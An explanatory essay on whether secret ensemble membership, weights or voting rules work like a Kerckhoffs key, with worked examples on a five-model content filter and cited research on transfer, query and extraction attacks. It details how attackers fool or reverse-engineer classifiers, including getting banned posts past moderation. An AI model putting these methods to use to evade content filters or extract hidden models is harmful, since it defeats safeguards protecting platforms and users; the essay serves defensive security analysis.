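# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret ensembles: does hiding the members or the voting rule add security?

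## What did Kerckhoffs demand, and what can an ensemble keep secret?

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key here is a small secret that is easy to replace and that ordinary use of the system does not reveal. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out the rule in *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in a French military journal. Computer security experts later applied it to much more than ciphers, and researchers who study attacks on machine learning now cite it too.

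An ensemble is a classifier that runs several models, called members, on the same input and combines their outputs into one answer. The rule for combining them, such as a majority vote, is the aggregation rule. Ensembles often make fewer mistakes than a single model. Some designers also hope that ensembles are harder to fool deliberately, especially if outsiders don't know the members or the aggregation rule. A cryptographer would ask whether such a secret works like a key or is just a design that nobody has found out yet.

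### The 1883 requirement

Kerckhoffs was writing for an army that wanted to send its orders by telegraph. He thought a few people exchanging letters for a short while could use almost any ingenious scheme, but an army needs a method that serves its commanders indefinitely, and they can't change their conventions whenever they like. He listed six requirements for such a method. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not require secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will. For convenience, the system should also suit the telegraph, need only one person to carry and operate it, and be easy to use under stress.

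Kerckhoffs's principle is his demand that a cipher system stay secure even if the enemy captures it. By "secret" he meant the material part of the system, such as the tables, code dictionaries or mechanical devices that people need to use it, and not the key. He argued against keeping these secret mainly because, if many people hold the equipment, any battle that one of them fights in can give it away, even if none of them is corrupt. On this ground alone he condemned the French army's code dictionary of the time. He also recalled that in Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

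Scrutiny was his other concern. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly, that students could describe to anyone they pleased, and that neighbouring countries could copy if they cared to. People who had never tried to break a cipher were, in his view, bad judges of one, and he was appalled to find professors recommending systems for war whose key a moderately experienced codebreaker would find within an hour. He told a story about this. During the Russo-Turkish war an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and a few hours later the officer had the text. (Luckily for the ministry, the officer was the minister's son.)

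Some officers thought these demands mattered little because battlefield orders go stale in three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and the army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Besides, once the enemy has broken one dispatch, they can immediately read every other dispatch in the same key. He called the power to change keys essential but warned against counting on it through a long campaign. A replaceable key therefore does not excuse a weak design, but an army that publishes its method still gains very little if it cannot change its key. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe point out that readers who know the rule that a system must be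 able to fall into enemy hands often forget the clause about replacing the key.

### Shannon's version

The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned the requirement into a mathematical assumption. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each possible key, together with the probability that the sender picks each key. Enciphering a message M with key i gives the cryptogram

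E = TᵢM,

and the receiver, who knows i, applies the inverse transformation to get M back. The enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities. The only thing the enemy lacks is i. It follows that a system with a single transformation has no secrecy at all, however intricate the transformation is, because the enemy can simply apply its inverse. What protects the message is the set of other keys the sender might have chosen. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the short form that people know as Shannon's maxim: "the enemy knows the system".

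Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which system they are facing, and he had two replies. One was that his definition already covers this case. If a codebreaker can't tell whether a message uses a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher (which switches alphabets from letter to letter), then the choice among the three is part of the key. Hiding such a choice can add little security. A simple substitution alphabet has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, while hiding which of the three cipher types is in use at most triples the number of possibilities the codebreaker would face with the largest type alone.

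His other reply was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run realistic, since designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. He compared it to the assumption in game theory that the opponent has discovered one's strategy. In the same paper, Shannon proved that a system that tolerates capture can be mathematically unbreakable, but only if it has at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Kerckhoffs had conceded that no such system could be unbreakable.

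### Two senses of obscurity

Computer scientists adopted the rule from cryptography in the 1970s. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, which Levchenko (2017) excerpts in the university course slides *Principles*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made "open design" one of eight principles for protection mechanisms. They argued that a mechanism should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Separating the keys from the mechanism lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without endangering security, and lets sceptical users check that it is good enough before relying on it. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret, which is the point Kerckhoffs had made about systems that pass through many hands.

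An army that loses a key can pick another, but if it loses a secret code dictionary, it has to compile a new one, print it and get it to every unit while the enemy reads the traffic. Petitcolas generalises from this to any security system: each secret is a place where the system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

"Security through obscurity" is the usual name for the opposite of Kerckhoffs's principle, but people use the phrase for two different practices. A designer may rely on a secret design as the main protection, so that a leak leaves the system unprotected. Or a designer may build a system that would stay secure after full disclosure and still not publish the design. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged the second practice in a footnote. Some people, especially those used to military security, accepted that a mechanism must not depend on attackers'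 ignorance but still wanted its design kept secret, because secrecy can make breaking in harder and, above all, raise the risk of being caught.

Kerckhoffs's requirement rules out only relying on a secret design. A system can meet it and still be kept secret, so an army could satisfy all six of his conditions without publishing a manual. Kerckhoffs himself went further and wanted the method taught in schools. If the design of a strong system leaks, the work needed to attack it falls to the level that the public design guarantees. If secrecy was the main protection, that work may fall to nearly nothing. The same distinction appears in machine learning, where *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) accepts that security should not rest on obscurity alone but notes that obscurity often helps.

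### How people attack a classifier

The attacks in question use adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines these broadly as inputs designed to force a machine-learning system into a wrong output. Most research adds that the change must be small. Given a natural input x, a measure of distance D and a small limit ε, the attacker looks for an x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε that the classifier gets wrong. For images, a common limit is that no pixel may change by more than ε. The size of the change matters less for malware, since the attacker only needs a file that still does its damage and that the detector classifies as harmless. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack.

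An attacker's options depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In a full-disclosure attack, usually called a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute which way to change each pixel to push the model towards a mistake. The standard method takes a small step in that direction, trims the result to stay within ε of the original, and repeats until the model's answer changes.

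A transfer attack does the same computation on a different model. The attacker has no access to the target's parameters, so they build or download other models for the same task (surrogates), make adversarial examples against those, and try them on the target. This works because an input that fools one model often fools another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) examines a version in which the attacker has complete access to the surrogates and sends the target no queries while preparing the examples. In a query attack, the attacker submits an input to the target, adjusts it based on the answer, and submits it again. The answer may be a full set of probabilities or just a label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability separately in its taxonomy of attacks on AI.

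Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle directly, telling researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They consider it unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker has only query access, but they let a defender hold back a small amount of information under conditions close to the definition of a key. They recommend testing against full disclosure because an attacker who has the whole system can run it locally, query it without limit and use it as a perfect surrogate. A defence that survives this attacker therefore survives weaker ones, but not necessarily the reverse. Secrecy can help a defender only by forcing the attacker to transfer attacks from other models or query the defender's system, and its value depends on how much harder the attack then becomes.

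### A filter with five members

A website might screen posts with a content filter made of five models. Each model votes to block or allow a post, and the filter blocks the post if at least three vote to block. The operator could try to hide three things about the filter.

One possible secret is the membership, meaning which five models are running. An attacker who knows the list and can download the same models has exact copies to use as surrogates. Another possible secret is the weight of each model's vote. In the plain version every vote counts equally, but suppose the operator gives one trusted model a weight of 0.4 and the other four 0.15 each, and blocks a post when the votes to block total more than half. An attacker who knows this needs to fool only the heavy model and any one of the others, which together have a weight of 0.55. An attacker who doesn't fool the heavy model has to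 fool all four light ones, because three of them total only 0.45. Membership and weights together make up the ensemble's composition.

The third thing an ensemble could keep secret is its aggregation rule, which determines how many members an attacker has to fool and how the filter treats ordinary users. Suppose that each member misclassifies 10% of banned posts and 10% of harmless posts, and that the members err independently. Three possible rules then compare as follows.

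| The filter blocks a post when | Members an attacker must fool | Banned posts it lets through | Harmless posts it blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any one member votes to block | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| at least three vote to block | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| all five vote to block | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

The top row looks best against an attacker, but it blocks two harmless posts in five, which few websites could live with. The majority vote is a compromise, and a surprisingly good one. It goes wrong only when three, four or five members err on the same post. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the chance is

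10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. Five mediocre filters make one filter with less than a tenth of the error, and this is the main reason people build voting systems at all.

The gain from voting depends on the members making errors independently. If all five err on the same posts, the majority is wrong on 10% of posts, the same as a single model. The vote can even do worse than a single model. Five members with a 10% error rate make an average of half an error per post between them, and a wrong majority takes at least three errors, so the vote could be wrong on up to one post in six, about 16.7%, if the errors always fell in groups of three. The vote would never be wrong if no more than two members ever erred on the same post. The 10% figure alone doesn't determine where in this range a real ensemble falls, but models trained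 on similar data are likely to share some errors.

An attacker makes this much worse, because the attacker chooses the post. The 10% is an average over the posts that people ordinarily write. It covers chance failures, where one member errs and the others outvote it, but not posts that someone has worded to fool all the members. Voting magnifies whichever way the members lean, so if a certain kind of rewording fools each member 90% of the time, the majority lets through 99.1% of such posts even when the members err independently, which is worse than relying on a single model. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion, while an attacker searches for that failure deliberately. To get a banned post past the five-member filter, an attacker needs only one wording that three members get wrong,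 and a low average error rate does not show that no such wording exists.

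## Does a hidden membership list or voting rule count as a key?

Carlini and colleagues say that any secret a defender holds back must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. These two conditions match the definition of a key.

Their example of a bad secret is a classifier that adds the same random vector to its scores for every input. Suppose that the public network gives an image the scores 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three classes, and that the defended system returns 0.75, 0.12 and 0.13. The difference is 0.05, −0.08 and 0.03, which is the secret, and the attacker can subtract it from every later answer. The defender can pick a new vector in an instant, but a single query will reveal that one too. (Random choices that the system makes afresh for each query do meet the conditions, as long as their distribution is public.)

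Cryptographers also take for granted that a key must come from a set too large to search and that a nearly right key must be useless. The simple substitution cipher meets only the first condition. It has 26! possible alphabets, or about 88 bits, where a secret of n bits is one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. Nobody could try that many by hand, yet people solve these ciphers as newspaper puzzles, because an alphabet with a few correct letters already reveals recognisable fragments of words to build on. With a modern cipher, a key that has one wrong bit out of 128 turns the message into noise, so a nearly right key looks like any other wrong key.

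### Guessing the secret

Suppose that the operator of the five-member content filter picks the members from 50 public models and keeps the choice secret. The number of possible sets is

50! / (5! × 45!) = 2,118,760,

or about 21 bits. A common cipher key has 128 bits, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A computer that checked a billion candidates a second would get through all the sets in two milliseconds and all the keys in about 10²² years. Checking a set is cheap, too. The attacker runs each of the 50 models once on a batch of test posts, stores the votes, and compares the majority vote of every possible five with the filter's real answers. A block-or-allow answer carries at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least 22 answers to be sure of finding the right set. In practice they need more, because models for the same task agree on most posts.

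Hiding the weights adds less security than you might expect from the number of possible weightings. There are 4,598,126 ways to split a total weight of 1 among five members in steps of 0.01, which would add 22 bits. But if each member votes only to block or allow, and the filter blocks a post when the votes to block carry more than half the weight, the weightings that cannot tie produce only 81 different filters. For example, a filter that gives its trusted model 0.4 and the others 0.15 each treats every post exactly as a filter with weights of 0.44 and 0.14 would. Membership and weights together therefore come to at most about 27 bits. Hiding the aggregation rule adds few bits, because only a handful of rules are in common use.

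An operator who trains the members privately does much better by this measure. Shu, Xia and colleagues (2020) built such a defence, *Omni*, for malware and intrusion detectors. They search a large space of training settings, assume that attackers will target the best model found, and build an ensemble from other models that perform nearly as well but have very different settings. The ranges they list allow about 8 × 10¹¹ settings for each model (the paper says 10¹³), or about 40 bits. Five such models would give roughly 190 bits, more than a 128-bit cipher key. Many of those settings would make poor detectors, but an attacker still could not realistically guess the exact ensemble.

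### A similar ensemble may be enough

That count overstates the security the secret adds, because an attacker doesn't need to know the exact ensemble. They need an input that the filter gets wrong, and the same input can fool many different filters. Suppose a wording fools 40 of the 50 public models. It beats the majority vote if it fools at least three of the five members, which happens in 2,016,508 of the 2,118,760 possible sets, or 95%. A wording that fools only 30 of the 50 still beats 69% of them. Hiding the list helps only because fooling 40 models is harder than fooling three known ones. Hidden weights and rules have the same weakness, since an input that fools every member gets past any weighting and any of the three rules in the earlier table.

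Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, turned this into an attack on image classifiers. Their attacker collects 20 public models and makes no attempt to find out what the target contains. The method looks for a changed image x′, within the limit ε, that makes the weighted sum

w₁L₁(x′) + w₂L₂(x′) + … + w₂₀L₂₀(x′)

as small as possible. Lᵢ measures how far model i is from giving the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The weights wᵢ, which add up to one, belong to the attacker's own ensemble and all start at 1/20. The attacker sends the resulting image to the target and stops if it works. If it doesn't, they pick one of the 20 models and make two new images, one with that model's weight a little higher and one with it a little lower. They send both, keep the weights that brought the target closer to the wrong answer, and move on to another model.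 Earlier attacks searched over between 1,000 and 7,500 numbers, while this one searches over 20.

Cai and colleagues allowed at most 50 queries per image and a change of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel. They counted an attack as a success only if the target gave one particular wrong label. On three standard image classifiers, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, they succeeded on 95.9%, 99.4% and 99.7% of images, with an average of two to three queries. The best earlier attacks needed about 70 to 100 queries on average to succeed on 85% to 95% of images. Against VGG-19, the first image, made with equal weights and no feedback from the target, worked 54% of the time. VGG-19 is a single model with no members to weigh, so the attacker's final weights do not estimate anything inside it.

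They also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service without knowing its models or its full list of labels. They changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, using 2.9 queries per image on average, though in this test any wrong label counted as a success.

This evidence applies to hidden ensembles only by extension, since the known targets were all single models. The 20 surrogates also included at least one close relative of each target, such as VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19. This similarity matters, as a further test on targets that return only a label shows. Cai and colleagues prepared a sequence of images in advance, using VGG-19 as a stand-in for the target, and then tried them one by one. They fooled five of six classifiers almost every time. The sixth was a large vision transformer, with a very different design from most of the surrogates, and they fooled it on 63% of images, up from 18% at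 the first query. An attacker who had known that the target was a transformer could have collected more transformers, so hiding an unusual member may add some security.

*RobustBlack* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on defended classifiers, still lists the approach as representative. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, finds high success rates for transfer attacks that adjust the weights of the attacker's own models. Attacks that make many variants of a single model tend to do worse, largely because the variants are too alike.

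### Working out the weights from the answers

Suppose next that an attacker does want the secret itself. They know the three members of an ensemble and can run them, and the system returns a weighted average of the members' scores. The members score one input 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. The system returns 0.64 and 0.47. So

0.9w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.2w₃ = 0.64

0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂ + 0.4w₃ = 0.47

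w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

Replacing w₃ with 1 − w₁ − w₂ leaves 0.7w₁ + 0.3w₂ = 0.44 and −0.1w₁ + 0.4w₂ = 0.07. The only solution is w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.3, which makes w₃ = 0.2. The attacker has all the weights after two queries, and would need 19 for an ensemble of 20. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes attacks of this kind, which solve for a model's parameters using the scores it returns for random queries.

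The same method can reveal the membership list. An attacker who knows only that the members come from 50 public models can treat all 50 as members, 45 of them with a weight of zero, and solve for 50 weights. That takes 49 scores, and an image classifier that returns a score for each of 1,000 classes could return all of them for one image. The members are the models whose weights come out above zero. Similar models give similar scores, so small errors would make the weights less accurate, and a careful attacker would use more images than the minimum.

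The operator can make this harder by returning less information. If the system in the example rounded to one decimal place, it would return 0.6 and 0.5, and the equations would give weights of about 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. These are wrong, but they rank the members correctly, and further queries would narrow the error. Rounding had a similarly mixed effect in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018), which covers attacks that work out a model's training settings from its parameters. Rounding the parameters raised the attackers' errors, but for one popular regression method the error stayed below about a thousandth even with only one decimal place.

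If the system returns only "block" or "allow", each answer gives the attacker an inequality instead of an equation. An attacker who can run the members will still find the voting rule quickly. They need one post that exactly one member votes to block and another that exactly three vote to block. A filter that acts on any single vote blocks both posts, a majority filter blocks only the second, and a filter that requires all five votes blocks neither. Weighted votes take a little longer. Five members can produce only 32 patterns of votes, so an attacker who has found a post for each pattern can learn how the filter treats every possible post with 32 queries. They still won't know whether the trusted model's weight is 0.4 or 0.44, but both weights give the same decisions.

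Unknown members are a much bigger obstacle than an unknown voting rule. If the attacker can't run the members, each query to a three-member system adds one equation and three new unknown scores, so the unknowns outnumber the equations. Different ensembles can also give identical answers. Two equally weighted members with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 return 0.7, and so does a single model with a score of 0.7. Without a list of candidates to compare against, an attacker can't identify the members from the outputs, however many queries they send.

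An attacker can sometimes copy the ensemble's behaviour without learning its membership, however. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) does this for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. The method requires a system that explains each decision by returning the closest input it would have classified differently. The attacker queries the middle of the input space, uses the explanation to find a boundary between classes, splits the space there, and repeats this in each part until no part contains a boundary. The result is a single decision tree that gives the same output as the forest for every possible input and contains none of the forest's members.

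In the worst case, a forest with 100 split points spread evenly over ten features would take on the order of ten billion queries. A system that gives no such explanations also reveals far less per query, and attackers then usually settle for approximate copies. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026), for instance, copies each forest of 100 trees with a single neural network.

### What researchers have inferred from outputs

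Few researchers have tested whether a system's outputs reveal that it is an ensemble. Oh and colleagues (2017) did so in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, as one of twelve questions. They trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying attributes such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the amount of training data. They discarded the weak networks and grouped networks with the same settings but different random seeds into ensembles. Then they trained another model, called a metamodel, to predict a network's attributes from its answers to 100 images.

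With full probabilities as answers, the metamodel got 73.4% of attributes right on average, against 34.9% for random guessing. Optimising the images for the purpose raised this to 80.1%, and returning only the top label cut it to 39.5%. On whether the target was an ensemble, where a guess is right half the time, the metamodel scored 54.0% with full probabilities, 62.4% with a ranking of the classes and 50.0% with the top label alone. This was an unusually hard test because the members of each ensemble were so alike. Oh and colleagues did not try to infer the number of members or their weights.

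They were much better at identifying the type of a single model. Given 19 public image classifiers from five families, the metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time after 100 queries and 94.8% after 1,000. They then measured how much this helped an attacker. Transfer attacks using surrogates from several families made the target misclassify 82.2% of images (the classifiers already got about 30% of the unaltered images wrong). The figure was 85.7% with surrogates from the predicted family, 86.2% with the true family, and 100% with the target's exact parameters. Hiding the family therefore lowered the misclassification rate by about four percentage points, and hiding the parameters lowered it by about another 14.

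These results assumed that the attacker had the target's training data. *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained the older method on networks that had learned from cartoons, and its accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40% when the target had learned from photos or sketches. *DREAM* also introduced a method that doesn't need the target's training data. It averaged between 48% and 57% on nine attributes, depending on the data, against 39.8% for guessing. The nine attributes did not include whether the target was an ensemble. Even these weak inferences helped with copying a model. When Li and colleagues made copies of a digit classifier that was 86.4% accurate, a copy with a random architecture reached 45.9%, one with the inferred architecture 62.8%, and one with the true architecture 68.5%.

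Most of the work in this kind of attack is preparation. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) gives 40 days of computing on one graphics processor as typical, the same amount Oh and colleagues used for their digit classifiers.

An attacker can now identify a language model far more cheaply, provided the model is on the attacker's list. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, recorded how often each of 94 models gives each answer to requests such as "Name a smell", and attributed new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. Forty one-word answers were enough to identify the exact model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance. Checking 96 commercial endpoints cost $7.20 and found one selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A one-line hidden instruction to the model lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*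 (2026) cites earlier work on 30 language models and real commercial services that found important limits to such identification.

Working out the internal dimensions of an unlisted model costs much more. In 2024, researchers recovered a language model's hidden dimension, roughly the width of its internal layers, from the scores its interface returned, and providers then restricted those scores. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got around the restrictions using only the probability of each word the model produced and the time it took to respond. Across 32 open models, it estimated the hidden dimension to within 23% on average. For models with more than three billion parameters, it also estimated the depth and total size to within about 53%. This took more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens (word pieces) for models with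 billions of parameters, or more than $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens. Restricting the scores therefore made extraction much more expensive and less precise, but still possible.

The closest work to uncovering a hidden composition concerns resellers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with questions about facts at the edge of the advertised model's knowledge, where that model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, and other models often give a different one. In simulations, the test detected the substitution 95% of the time when as few as 15% of requests went to the substitute. It can also estimate the substitute's share of requests. If the substitute alone would raise the rate of mismatched answers by 40 points, and the auditor sees a rise of 6 points, the share is about 6/40, or 15%. Once the questions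 are prepared, an audit costs about $0.67 even for a top model. The method doesn't carry over directly to ensembles, because a reseller sends each request to a single model, while an ensemble combines all its members in every answer.

### Replacing the members

An operator who fears that the secret has leaked can change it, as an army changes its keys. The weights are only a few numbers, so they take seconds to change. The aggregation rule is just as quick to change but has few usable alternatives. The strictest and loosest rules in the earlier table make far too many mistakes on ordinary posts, so the operator will end up near a majority vote whatever the attacker knows.

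Members are harder to replace than the voting rule. Oh and colleagues needed only five minutes to train each small digit classifier, but large models can take weeks, and the operator has to test every replacement. The search that Shu and colleagues run reduces this work because it leaves a pool of trained models that could serve as spares. The pool can still run out, since fifty models make only ten ensembles of five with no member in common. Swapping one member at a time makes the pool last longer, but the attacker still has exact copies of the other four members, and fooling three is enough to win a majority vote.

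The operator also has to change the ensemble faster than an attacker can recover it. If 49 scores are enough to recover the members and weights, changing the ensemble weekly doesn't help against an attacker who can collect that many scores within a week. If the members change for every query, the membership is no longer a fixed secret and works more like fresh randomness.

Rotation takes away the attacker's exact copies, and the gap between 86% and 100% in Oh and colleagues' experiments suggests that these are worth having. But unlike a new cipher key, which makes everything the enemy knew about the old one useless, a new ensemble leaves the attacker's surrogates useful, because its members perform the same task, often after training on the same data. Cai and colleagues used the same 20 surrogates against all three of their main targets. An operator who had switched from VGG-19 to ResNeXt-50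 between attacks would have gained nothing, since the attack needed fewer queries against ResNeXt-50.

The table compares the ensemble's secrets with an ordinary cipher key on all four tests.

| Secret | Easy to replace? | Impossible to extract by querying? | Too many to guess? | Near guess worthless? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128-bit cipher key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A key |
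| Members from a public pool | Only while spares last | No; 49 scores can reveal five members out of 50 | No; about 21 bits | No | Not a key |
| Privately trained members | Slowly, at the cost of training | Mostly, though attackers can copy the ensemble's behaviour | Yes | No | Not a key, but it denies attackers exact copies |
| Weights | Yes | No, if the attacker can run the members | No; 81 different filters for five voting members | No | Not a key |
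| Aggregation rule | Yes, but with few usable alternatives | No, if the attacker can run the members | No; a handful of rules | No; fooling every member beats them all | Not a key |

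## Does an attacker who can send queries need to know what is inside?

Hiding the members denies an attacker exact copies to practise on, but an attacker who can query the system can practise on the system itself. Seen from outside, an ensemble with members f₁ to fₙ and aggregation rule A is a single function,

F(x) = A(f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)),

and a query attack uses only the value of F. The attacker would follow the same steps if F were a single model, or a clerk typing out the answers by hand.

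### How the search works

Suppose a system returns only a label, and an attacker wants it to label a particular photo of a cat as a dog. *GuidedRay* (2026), an attack for this setting, assumes the attacker has at least one picture that the system already labels as a dog. In a simple version of the search, the attacker blends the two pictures half and half and submits the blend. If the answer is "dog", the next blend contains more of the cat, and if the answer is "cat", it contains more of the dog. Each query halves the range where the label must change, so ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the distance between the pictures.

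That blend probably still looks far too much like a dog, so the attacker tries other directions away from the cat photo, keeps the one that reaches a wrong label with the smallest change, and continues until that change is within the limit ε or the queries run out. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) sets up its attack as this search for the shortest route to the boundary between labels. It treats the target as an oracle, which returns a label for each query and reveals nothing else. A defence inside the target may change the labels, but as *GuidedRay* notes, it does not change the attacker's access.

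Scores make the search easier, because the attacker can see whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. *Square Attack* (2019) changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the scores move towards a mistake, and tries another square. Its standard limit is 10,000 queries per image, and a limit of 200 or fewer counts as low.

Other attacks use scores to estimate slopes. Suppose that an ensemble averages five members, and that making one pixel slightly brighter changes their scores for "cat" by 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0 and 0.01. An attacker who can see inside the ensemble can compute all five changes and average them to get 0.01. An attacker who can only send queries submits the image with and without the brighter pixel, and sees the average score change by 0.01. That takes two queries whether the ensemble has five members or fifty. Different hidden weights could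 change the result, but the attacker would measure it in the same way.

The search doesn't use the members or their weights, so its length depends on the shape of the combined boundary. Adding members does not always make that shape more complicated. If each member separates two classes with a straight line and the system averages their scores, the combined boundary is also a straight line, whether there are three members or 300. If the members vote instead, the boundary can have corners where their lines cross, so three members can give it three corners. But an attacker who starts from one image only has to find the nearest stretch of the boundary and can ignore corners elsewhere.

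### A minimum number of queries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, studied the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm but not the training data, so it does not know exactly which classifier training produced. The attacker asks q yes-or-no questions about the classifier's labels and must then commit to a plan for changing every possible input. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that someone with full knowledge of the classifier could cause. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker succeeds 99% of the time.

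The proof is a counting argument. There are only 2^q possible sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the plans together then cover at most a share 2^q × s, which has to reach 0.99, and so

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s).

If no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An attacker needs more queries when the boundary is harder to predict without the training data.

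For the content filter with five secret members out of 50, the same counting would give a minimum of 22 queries if every wording got past only one of the possible sets. The minimum falls to one if the attacker has a wording that gets past 95% of them. Most of the secret's entropy therefore has no effect on whether the attack works.

The number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on how the classifier learns. Głuch and Urbanke analysed a task in which the two classes lie on two parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, draws a jagged boundary that shifts with every example, and they proved that the minimum number of queries grows in proportion to the number of examples. A classifier that draws one straight line between the segments gives much less protection, because the attacker can find two points on the line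 with two binary searches, regardless of the number of training examples.

For many learning algorithms, they also proved a minimum number of queries, which rises as the classifier makes fewer errors. It rises slowly, since halving the error rate adds only one query if the share of inputs open to attack stays the same. For example, earlier researchers estimated that a network trained on an artificial task errs on roughly one ordinary input in 10²⁰. If half of all inputs were still open to attack and the errors were spread evenly, the minimum for such a network would be about 64 queries. Real attacks may need many more, but a minimum of 64 is not much of an obstacle when the usual test allows thousands.

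Głuch and Urbanke did not analyse ensembles, but their result suggests that a more complicated boundary forces attackers to use more queries only if they can't predict the complications. Privately trained members could make the boundary hard to predict, since each has quirks from its own training. But averaging tends to cancel these quirks, so a large ensemble of similar models may be easier to predict than any one of its members. An attacker could then train a similar ensemble and work out most of the attack without any queries.

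### Members with secret keys

The clearest test of secrecy against queries comes from *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024). The ensemble's members were vision transformers, neural networks that read an image as a grid of small blocks, and each had its own secret key. A key is a reordering of the 768 numbers that make up one block of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours. The researchers trained each member on images after shuffling every block with that member's key.

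When a user submits an ordinary image, the system makes one shuffled copy per member, runs each member on its own copy and averages the outputs. There are 768! possible keys, or about 6,260 bits, so nobody will guess one.

The attacker in these tests knows the architecture, the training data and how the defence works, and lacks only the keys. Iijima and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three follow gradients, the pixel-by-pixel directions that a full-disclosure attack computes, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only queries. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and by at most 4 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A fixed ensemble uses every member for every answer, while a random one averages at least three members picked afresh for each query. The table gives the percentage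 of images that each system classified correctly.

| System | Data | No attack | Worst of three gradient attacks | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, no key | CIFAR-10 | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| One model with a key | CIFAR-10 | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 |
| Fixed ensemble of four | CIFAR-10 | 98.27 | 98.18 | 1.54 |
| Fixed ensemble of five | CIFAR-10 | 98.29 | 98.23 | 1.68 |
| Random ensemble of four | CIFAR-10 | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 |
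| Random ensemble of five | CIFAR-10 | 98.23 | 98.18 | 80.08 |
| Fixed ensemble of four | ImageNet | 79.82 | 79.82 | 7.37 |
| Random ensemble of four | ImageNet | 79.75 | 79.76 | 67.01 |

The gradient attacks did almost nothing to the ensembles when the attacker didn't have the keys, but Square Attack did just as well against the model with a key as against the one without. The attacker doesn't need the key, because the system applies the right one to every image it receives, including the attacker's. Using four secret keys instead of one raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point, and adding a fifth raised it by another 0.14 points.

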